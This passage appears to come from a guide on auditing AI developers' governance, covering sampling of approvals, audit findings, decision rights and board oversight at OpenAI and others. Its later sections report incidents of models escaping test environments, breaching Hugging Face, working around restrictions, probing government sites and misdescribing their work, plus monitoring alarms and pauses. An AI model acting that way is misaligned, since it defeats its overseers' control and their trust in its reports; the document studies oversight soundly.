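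With 20 requests, the auditor would find no violations 36% of the time and so miss the problem. With 59, the figure falls to just under 5%. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a table from an accountants' sampling guide, gives a matching result. An auditor who finds no violations in 60 cases can conclude that the true violation rate is at most 4.9%, with a 5% risk of being wrong. One violation among the 60 raises that limit to 7.7%.

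Staff may sometimes break a rule even if an auditor finds no violations in a sample of 59 requests. If 1% of requests broke the rule, a sample of that size would contain no violations 55% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample 299 requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, mentions 5% as a violation rate that a financial auditor might tolerate when relying heavily on a control. For access to a dangerous model, one unapproved request in twenty could be far too many. The auditor and the board should agree on a tolerable rate before anyone draws the sample.

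The calculation also works only if the requests are chosen at random. If the auditor picks the most suspicious requests, or the company picks the tidiest, the auditor can't use the results to draw reliable conclusions about the rest. Suspicious cases are still worth examining, but the auditor should report them separately.

Releases are much rarer than access requests. Suppose the company made 12 releases in the year, two of them without approval before launch, and the auditor picks four at random. The chance that the first was approved before launch is 10 in 12. If it was, the chance for the second is 9 in 11, then 8 in 10 for the third and 7 in 9 for the fourth. Multiplying these shows that the auditor would miss both violations 42% of the time. The simpler formula would give 48%, because both it and the McGraw Hill table assume a population so large that removing one case makes no difference.

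To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two, the auditor would need to examine nine of the 12 releases. If only one release lacked approval, even a sample of 11 would miss it one time in 12. Sampling makes little sense with so few releases. *AS 1105* suggests examining every item when there are only a few large ones, and the same reasoning applies to releases, overrides and other rare decisions with serious consequences.

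An auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, as *AS 2315* explains. In the invented company, the release register contains 11 releases, but the deployment logs show 12. The missing one is a small model that went live in February, and the auditor finds no approval for it. An auditor who relied on the register would have found only the May violation, even after examining every entry.

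The record of an approval may also have been lost. The auditor can check whether counting a missing approval as a violation would change the overall conclusion. One lost email probably wouldn't matter among thousands of access requests, but it could among 12 releases. In that case the auditor would have to look for other evidence, such as messages from that week or a backup of the approval system.

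### Writing the finding

In a finding, the auditor compares what they discovered with what the rule required. The IIA's guide tells auditors to work with management to identify the cause and possible effects, and to rate the finding by how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Common ratings are high, medium and low. In one of the guide's examples, staff often skip a check that matches orders, deliveries and invoices because it slows them down. The guide suggests this could be rated "high" because it could let errors or fraud through.

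Gomez and colleagues include a model finding for an AI developer, with a rating, an impact, a recommendation, a response from management and an owner. In their example, rated medium, the company deleted conversation records under its normal retention schedule before anyone could use them to investigate an incident. The invented release could lead to a finding like this:

| Part | Invented finding |
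|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Two of 12 releases in the year to 30 June went live without the head of safety's prior written confirmation or a written override by the chief executive. |
| Evidence | For the May release: the safety report of 4 May, the head of safety's message of 8 May recommending a delay, the log of the launch on 14 May, the approval dated 16 May, and the committee paper of 20 May. For the February release: a launch log, and no approval or override on file. Interviews with the chief executive, head of safety and release manager. |
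| Cause | The release system accepts "pending" as an approval, and the release manager treats silence as consent. |
| Impact | A model can reach customers before anyone with authority has accepted its risks in writing. In May, the faulty filter remained in use for 32 days, and the board committee had no chance to question the launch beforehand. |
| Recommendation | Change the release system so that it blocks publication until it holds either the head of safety's confirmation for that version of the model, or the chief executive's written override and proof that the committee has received notice. |
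| Management response | Management accepts the recommendation but considers the rating too high. |
| Owner | Head of release engineering |
| Due date | 31 October |

The head of product wants the rating reduced to medium because nobody has reported any harm from the filter. *AS 2201*, a standard for financial audits, bases the severity of a weakness on what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error might be, whether or not an error has happened yet. The auditor keeps the rating at high because the next fault could be worse, and the system would let it through in the same way.

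The finding does not show that the launch was a mistake. The chief executive might have had good reasons for it and could have approved the same launch while following the rules.

Brundage and colleagues say the company should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before the auditor finishes, without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. If the chief executive found an email from 9 May setting out her reasons for going ahead, the auditor would have to revise the finding. The email would not change the findings about the failure to inform the committee in time or the February release.

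The auditor also has to reach an overall conclusion about release approvals. The IIA suggests rating them satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory, and notes that one serious finding can outweigh several minor ones. "Unsatisfactory" seems fair here because staff could have published any of the 12 releases without approval, even though ten were approved on time.

### Following up

In October, the head of release engineering reports that the system now blocks unapproved releases. The auditor tries to publish a harmless test model without an approval, and the system blocks the attempt. This is good evidence that the new design works, but weaker evidence of how people will behave when a real launch is at stake, because they may find another way to publish or pressure the head of safety to sign. The PCAOB expects a new control to have operated long enough to be tested before an auditor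 relies on it. Because the developer releases about one model a month, the auditor might leave part of the finding open until several more have gone through the system.

Management may instead decide to accept the weakness. If the chief audit executive believes that this exceeds the risk the company has agreed to take, the IIA requires them to discuss it with senior management and, if that does not resolve the matter, escalate it to the board. The chief audit executive isn't responsible for resolving the risk.

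The company must also decide whether to release other models while the repair is under way. Homewood and colleagues set out three options: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. If nothing is delayed, managers have little reason to hurry the repair. If the company must comply everywhere first, a minor paperwork lapse could hold up a launch, and staff may turn against the reviews.

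If the company takes the middle option, it should choose the key areas before the review begins, as with the auditor's questions. Approval before release is an obvious candidate. The invented company could still launch models before October if someone outside the product team checked by hand that each launch had been approved.

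## Who has the right to decide on training, internal use and release

The invented company had a clear written rule on who could approve a release. At a real developer, the auditor often has to find the rule first. Parts of it may be in a safety framework and parts in a legal filing or a blog post, and some decisions may have no written rule. A decision-rights table lists the rules, and the decisions that lack one, on a single page.

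### Building the table

Each row of the table is a decision: starting or pausing training, letting staff use a model, releasing it, weakening a safeguard, granting an exception to the framework, or changing the framework itself. The columns show who proposes the decision, who advises, who decides, who can veto, and who must be told. The auditor fills in the cells from the written rules, then interviews the people named there separately and asks who decides. If the head of research and the head of safety both claim the same decision, the auditor can record a finding without reading any test reports. Finally, the auditor picks a few real decisions and looks up who made them.

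Some rows need splitting because, for example, an engineer on night duty may have the right to stop a training run but not to restart it. The veto column should distinguish a board whose approval is required before a release from one that can only reverse it afterwards, which is a weaker right. The difference is greatest when the company publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall them. The auditor records in the last column who must be told of a decision and when.

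Companies often write commitments such as "We will not deploy", which are promises by the whole company and don't name who decides, so the auditor's "decides" cell stays empty. Most frameworks still give the auditor a starting point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists accountability, conditions for halting development, and procedures for updating the policy among the elements that developers' policies share.

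### From recommendation to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose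 better ones or a more restricted release.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

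Suppose the biological filter's fault came to light at OpenAI. The group could recommend that only vetted researchers get the model until the filter is repaired, and the chief executive could reject this and launch. An auditor could report the override but would struggle to prove that it broke the framework. OpenAI promises not to release a High-capability model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group is responsible for assessing this, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision. A chief executive who honestly thought the filter good enough could therefore claim to have complied.

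The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how severe harm might come about, and in ambiguous cases it decides whether the framework covers a model. The coverage decision matters a great deal because a model outside the framework doesn't go through the rest of the process.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise a matching internal record of the chief executive's reasoning, although it says it will publish the reasons for major deployments. An auditor could therefore find a full record of the group's advice but only a public explanation of the chief executive's decision.

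A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the European Code. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. Both are companies, so the public text doesn't identify an executive who would have to answer for a late repair. For Europe, the document is only a public summary, and the full version may name one.

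The table below combines the two frameworks with a rule on emergency stops that OpenAI published in August 2026. "Not stated" means none of these documents names anyone. "General rule" means the entry is based on the clause that gives the chief executive or a designate all final decisions.

| Decision | Proposes | Advises | Decides | Can veto | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or pausing training | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group, if the Preparedness Framework applies | Chief executive or designate (general rule); response teams can pause an activity after an alert | Board, by reversing the decision | Not stated |
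| Internal use | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group, for major new agents | Chief executive or designate (general rule); the newer framework names nobody | Board, by reversing the decision | Not stated |
| Release | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | Chief executive or designate | Board, by reversing the decision; its safety committee can also halt a release | The public, for major releases; no stated duty to tell the board before launch |
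| Weakening a safeguard because a rival lacks it | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate (general rule) | Board, by reversing the decision | The public |
| Granting an exception | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
| Changing the Preparedness Framework | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board, by reversing the decision | Not stated |
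| Changing the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group or any of several senior executives | Legal department runs the process with other staff | Not stated | Not stated | Board safety committee and Irish board, for material changes; the public within 30 days |

The row on exceptions has the least in it. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent risks, but this only speeds up the group's review. The chief executive can decide without the group, which could work as an exception in practice. Nothing in the public text requires the chief executive to give a reason, set an end date or tell the committee.

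OpenAI's conditions for weakening a safeguard are much stricter. The company may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions don't cover ordinary reasons for weakening a filter, such as complaints from chemists whose harmless questions it blocks. Such a change goes back to the group only if it is significant enough to make the existing reports out of date, so the auditor should ask who decides whether it is.

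OpenAI will present the directors with material updates to the newer framework "for oversight". The phrase could mean that the directors approve each update or only that they are told about it. The minutes would show whether they have ever sent an update back.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. This suggests that the prospectus doesn't require board approval, but Frazier's impression of a long filing is weaker evidence than a clause in it, and the company may well have an internal rule that investors never see. The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's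 directors has power over who sits on the board, which is different from a right to approve releases.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was more specific. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for implementing the policy, together decided whether to go ahead with a deployment. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but neither had to agree. The board had to approve any changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

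Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, "appropriate" governance bodies had to approve the company's response once a model came close to a dangerous capability. The framework listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but didn't specify which had final authority.

Companies revise these policies, so an auditor needs the version in force on the day of each decision. In the next table, "open" marks a cell that the auditor would have to fill from the company's internal rules.

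| Decision | Who decides at Anthropic | Who decides at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or pausing training | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions (2025 rule) | Open |
| Internal use | Open | Open |
| Release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rule); unclear from the prospectus | One or more councils (2025 rule) |
| Weakening a safeguard | Open | Open |
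| Granting an exception | Open | Open |
| Changing the framework | Board, after consulting the trust (2025 rule) | Open |

The table should also include decisions not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The auditor should find out who at Anthropic reached that conclusion, and whether anyone who disagreed could have forced the company to reconsider.

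### What can be wrong with the table

OpenAI's newer framework probably leaves one decision with no owner and another with two. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but the framework doesn't name the approver. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while the safety committee of OpenAI's parent foundation oversees decisions under the older framework. If the Irish directors wanted to keep a model out of Europe and the foundation's committee was content with a worldwide release, the public documents don't settle who would prevail. An auditor can put this case to both groups separately and compare their answers.

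Staff may also mistake an adviser for the decider. If employees at OpenAI talk about a model having "passed" the Safety Advisory Group, they may believe that the group can stop a launch. The auditor should look for recommendations that the chief executive rejected. If there are none in several years, the chief executive and the group may have agreed every time, or the group may have learned to recommend only what the chief executive would accept. Early drafts of the recommendations would help the auditor tell which happened. In other cases, the chief executive signs whatever arrives, so the advisers are in effect deciding.

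The person who decides on a release may have a personal reason to launch. Under OpenAI's public rules, the chief executive could designate the head of product to approve a release. The auditor should therefore read that person's bonus terms and launch targets, and check whether a delay would cost them money. The pressure on chief executives is harder to remove. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic's disagreement over safety could put them on different release schedules while both prepared to go public.

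Delegation is often necessary, but companies don't always record it. The invented company's release manager treated silence as consent and made decisions he had no right to make. OpenAI's public rules don't require the chief executive to designate someone in writing. An auditor would ask for a dated document that names the person, the decisions covered and the date the authority ends.

OpenAI has delegated one emergency power in more detail. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an alarm that alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely violations of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The rule doesn't specify who may restart it.

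IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also describes a "control room" at the company that can halt further model output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. The auditor would want a list of the people who can give that order, and would ask one of them to give it in a drill.

The last common fault is a gate that covers release but not internal use. For a model with High biological capability, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Staff could use the model with the faulty filter if the company met its security requirements. This may be reasonable for biological misuse, since employees are fewer than customers and easier to identify. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards before large-scale internal use to protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

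A release gate would not have prevented two recent incidents at OpenAI, because they happened during testing and internal use. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 escaped their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also paused internal deployment of another model after it had worked around restrictions during long tasks.

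OpenAI has since extended its review requirements. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external use. It adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. An auditor can't tell from "may" which decisions go to the group. To test the internal-use requirement, an auditor can find the date when staff first had access to a model and check whether an approval came before it.

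### The pause and the withheld model

OpenAI had already slowed training once before September. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The August post describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run remained on hold, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the company's strictest security requirements.

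This may have complied with the framework, since OpenAI had tightened its controls and wrote only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold. Someone had to decide either that the evidence did not require a full halt or that the new controls were enough to continue, but the August post doesn't identify who did.

Another problem is that accounts of the September pause differ on its timing. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision on or about Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. IT之家, summarising OpenAI's November post, connects the pause to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models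 for 11 days.

Judging the decision depends on when the general pause began. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If the pause began that day, the 20th, someone with authority acted fast. If it began on the 25th, five days passed, and an auditor would ask what was still running and who had allowed it. The response team may instead have stopped one run on the 20th, and someone more senior may have stopped the others later. The logs of the stop orders should show which of these happened.

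The response team's authority covers the activity that set off the alarm. Pausing all training of the most advanced models is a much larger decision, and under the general rule it would belong to the chief executive or a designate. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An auditor cannot test this condition without knowing which safeguards the company meant and who had to be confident that they were in place. The most useful record would be a list of conditions written when the pause began, with a signed approval to restart.

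OpenAI announced on Monday 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News reported that the bar concerned whether the model stayed within its authorisation and how it described the work it had done. Jain said the new model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, but it had to be persistent without exceeding its instructions.

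Applied to both decisions, the table looks like this:

| Role | Pausing training | Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed it | Not named | Researchers raised concerns |
| Advised | Not named | Not named |
| Decided | "OpenAI" | "OpenAI"; the head of safety systems explained the decision |
| Could have vetoed it | Board, under the general rule | Board, under the general rule |
| Heard of it | The public; no date given for the board | The public, on 28 September; no date given for the board |

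Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and may have been the designate, but the explanation alone is not enough to put Jain in the "decided" cell. The auditor would ask for the written designation, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the dated decision, and any notice to the board's safety committee.

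The auditor would also need to know which rule OpenAI was applying. The framework's thresholds concern severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. A model could fail the test Jain described by giving a false account of its work, yet cross none of those thresholds. OpenAI may have used a separate release standard, in which case the decision may have followed a different route and never reached the group. The test results alone wouldn't show which standard applied, so the auditor would need the pass mark and a record of who set it before the results came in.

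News reports also disagree about what OpenAI decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing The Wall Street Journal, said OpenAI had cancelled a launch planned for October. A cancelled model should need a new approval before release, whereas a delayed one can go out once someone lifts the hold. Engadget added that OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so the decision stopped one product while training of the underlying model could continue.

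Both decisions were cautious and probably expensive, so they are some evidence that safety concerns can change OpenAI's plans, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped the chief executive from going ahead. If the chief executive agreed with the safety staff in September, nobody had to use a veto, so the episode did not test that part of the table.

OpenAI may soon have better records of such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still turning this into a formal framework. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. The guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of AI agents' actions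 in storage that nobody can alter, which would help an auditor reconstruct an incident, but the auditor would still need a comparable record of what the managers did.

### Should the chief executive have the last word?

There is a good case for letting the chief executive decide on a general pause in training, because a pause affects research, product launches and revenue at once, and the chief executive has authority over all of them. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research. A safety group without control of the budget would find it hard to impose such costs on other departments. It also helps to have one person answer for the outcome, because members of a committee can each say that the others were in favour.

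Speed also matters in choosing who should hold these rights. An advisory group that could block every decision until it agreed might delay an emergency stop as easily as a launch. Directors may be unable to judge a technical dispute in an afternoon.

The case against letting the chief executive decide on releases starts with incentives, and it applies even if the chief executive acts in good faith. At OpenAI, the chief executive receives the Safety Advisory Group's advice but also appoints the group, directly or through a designate, and decides each year whether to reappoint its members. A member who objected to several launches might reasonably worry about being replaced. The chief executive can also act without the group, and the public rules don't guarantee that the board will hear of a disputed launch in time to prevent it. Reversing a release a week later may be too late if someone has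 already used the model to do harm.

Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly called for a slowdown, and Uthmeier invited him to join the request. A court order would give a veto over training to someone the chief executive does not control. It would also require judges to choose an overseer for technical decisions that may need to be made within hours.

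Most arguments for letting the chief executive decide are about stopping quickly, while most arguments against are about going ahead when others object. The right to stop and the right to proceed can belong to different people. A company could let the chief executive, the head of safety or the team on duty each order a pause, but require a second approval to launch against the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which had two deciders, came close to this, although its strength would depend on whether the chief executive could dismiss the other decider.

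If a second approval is needed, an overcautious objector could keep a useful model from customers, or delay one that fixes a dangerous fault in its predecessor. The company could limit this risk by requiring written reasons for an objection and giving the board's safety committee three days to settle the dispute. The safety team found the fault in the biological filter ten days before the launch, so the committee would have had a week to spare.

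## Whether the board can oversee safety and does

A board safety committee can settle a dispute over a launch in three days only if its members understand the dispute and are willing to disappoint the chief executive. Some committees could manage neither, perhaps including some of those that the White House Accord calls for, so the auditor has to find out more than whether a committee exists. Five tests cover most of it:

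| Test | What the auditor asks | Records to read | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Would a member lose money, a job or a customer by voting no? | Appointment letters, shareholdings, declarations of interest, recusals in the minutes | The chief executive picks the members, or members vote on launches that their own companies profit from |
| Expertise | Could the members tell a good safety report from a bad one? | Biographies, training records, contracts with advisers, questions noted in the minutes | Nobody can challenge the test results, and every adviser works for management |
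| Information | Does bad news arrive complete, and in time to act on it? | Board papers and the dates they went out, earlier drafts, the safety team's original reports | Members see only management's summary, or see it after the launch |
| Authority | Can the committee stop a release, or only advise? | Charter, bylaws, contracts between group companies | Executives may go ahead while the committee is still deciding |
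| Use | What has the committee done with its powers? | Attendance, minutes, the list of agreed actions, changes to launch plans | Members miss meetings, ask nothing, or let agreed actions lapse |

A committee needs to pass all five. Even a committee with two excellent scientists cannot stop the launch if it learns of the faulty biological filter a week afterwards, or if it learns in time but may only advise.

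Stock-exchange rules on independence mostly concern whether a director works for the company or has a large business tie to it. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, set a much higher standard. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to rule on its content decisions. They want overseers who control their own membership, whose decisions bind the company, and whose funding the company cannot withdraw. Few boards could meet this standard, because shareholders normally elect directors. But an auditor can still check who controls a committee's funding. If the committee has to ask the chief executive for money to hire a technical adviser, the chief executive has some control over what it can find out.

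A legal article on Mondaq suggests that companies consider requiring at least one director on the relevant committee to have AI experience, and that they add AI oversight to the committee's charter. One expert may not be enough. If the minutes show the same person asking every technical question, the other members may be following that person's lead.

Accurate minutes can also mislead. Suppose the committee received a 300-page safety report on a Friday evening, with the faulty filter described on page 212, and met on Monday morning. The minutes would correctly record that the members had received the report. The auditor should ask each member separately what they understood about the filter when they voted.

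The list of agreed actions is often better evidence of oversight than the minutes. If the committee asked for a retest by 1 June and no result came, the auditor can check whether anyone on the committee noticed.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board of November 2023 would have passed the authority test easily. Its directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, so they could dismiss the chief executive even if this endangered a company worth more than $80 billion. They dismissed him, but he returned within days, after Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and employees who held valuable shares pressed for his return.

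A board's legal power is usable only if its decision can survive the reaction. The directors could legally remove Altman, but the company could not run without the people who objected.

An auditor can check whether the directors have prepared for dismissing the chief executive, even though a dismissal can't be rehearsed. The directors should know who would take over immediately, whether that person has agreed, and which contracts would let a large investor or a supplier of computing power withdraw. They also need reasons they can show to staff. In 2023 OpenAI's board gave no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to him and the value of their shares.

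A board can halt a release more easily than it can dismiss a chief executive, because the company loses some weeks of revenue but keeps its leader, and most staff have no reason to resign. But if the chief executive ignored the halt, the directors' last resort would be dismissal, and they would face the same problem as in 2023.

It is still unclear how much those directors knew about the company's products. Stokel-Walker recounts that the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded that a breakdown in trust had prompted it, rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. The episode still matters for safety, because directors who distrust the chief executive can't rely on that person's account of a model's risks.

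Some of the people involved testified under oath in spring 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Shivon Zilis, a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that management had not told the board about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, said Altman told one person one thing and the next the opposite.

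Murati also gave an example that an auditor could check. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". On 7 May the jury heard from a director who had voted for the dismissal, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofit governance. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that all three suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

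Altman disputed this picture of him and described himself in court as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Each of these witnesses had something at stake: Zilis has close personal ties to Musk, Murati runs a competing company, and Altman was a defendant. The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict was on Musk's claims and doesn't settle what the directors had known.

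An auditor with access to the records could settle much of the dispute without deciding who was honest. The board papers from autumn 2022 would show whether ChatGPT was on the agenda, and the lawyers could say whether they had cleared the model. Even if nobody told the directors about ChatGPT, management may not have broken any rule. OpenAI launched it as a research preview, and few people there expected it to matter so much. A board that wants to hear about launches in advance has to specify which ones.

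### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its first Safety and Security Committee in mid-2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and reports that the committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns. Altman's departure removed an obvious conflict, since the committee reviews release decisions that OpenAI's rules assign to the chief executive.

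The committee's current powers come largely from an agreement made in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control, including the sole right to appoint the company's directors. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on terms set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments.

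On paper, the committee has broad authority. It belongs to the foundation, and it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. In the case of the faulty filter, it wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the safety framework. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so they could not lawfully weigh the cost to shareholders of a six-week delay. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

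Under the memorandum, the committee will also get an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the foundation and the company. This could mean that every major launch needs the committee's approval, or only that the committee may object. Under the first reading, the auditor should look for a dated approval for each major launch and report any that are missing. Under the second, a launch may go ahead even if the committee hasn't heard about it.

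The contract would show which reading is right, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned over the restructuring. The company also had not explained what it counts as "safety and security". A faulty biological filter would surely qualify, but OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the group also asks about, might not.

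Independence is harder to establish. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other directors were supervising a company they also helped to run. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Overlap lets directors on both boards hear the company's news at first hand, but it also means that they review their own decisions. The memorandum tries to manage this by requiring annual training on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so the company helps prepare these directors to oversee it independently.

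A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. This doesn't prove that either would favour a risky launch, but an auditor should check whether their businesses were waiting for a model when they voted on it, and whether they declared that interest.

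In September 2026, Paul Christiano became the second OpenAI Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter has similar observation rights.

Both attorneys general had required a second foundation-only director within a year, but their wording differs slightly. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies that. California's text requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't count. California may well accept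 Christiano, but an auditor should ask for its agreement in writing.

The committee is strongest on expertise. Kolter researches AI safety and how machine-learning systems withstand attack. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. His former job makes him better able to question the safety team, but because of it the auditor should also ask whether he still has any financial interest in the company.

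Christiano also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models. The foundation's announcement states that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This protects the government's work from his role at OpenAI but doesn't stop him from voting on the committee. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that view is unlikely to approve launches without scrutiny.

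However, two experts with other jobs can't read everything the company produces. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. An auditor should look for a budget, a list of people who work for the committee, and any request the company refused.

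The committee's right to information also has a gap. Its chair, Kolter, receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else on safety that management shares with that board. If management doesn't tell the board about the filter, this right doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. The committee can demand reports, but its members must first know what to ask for.

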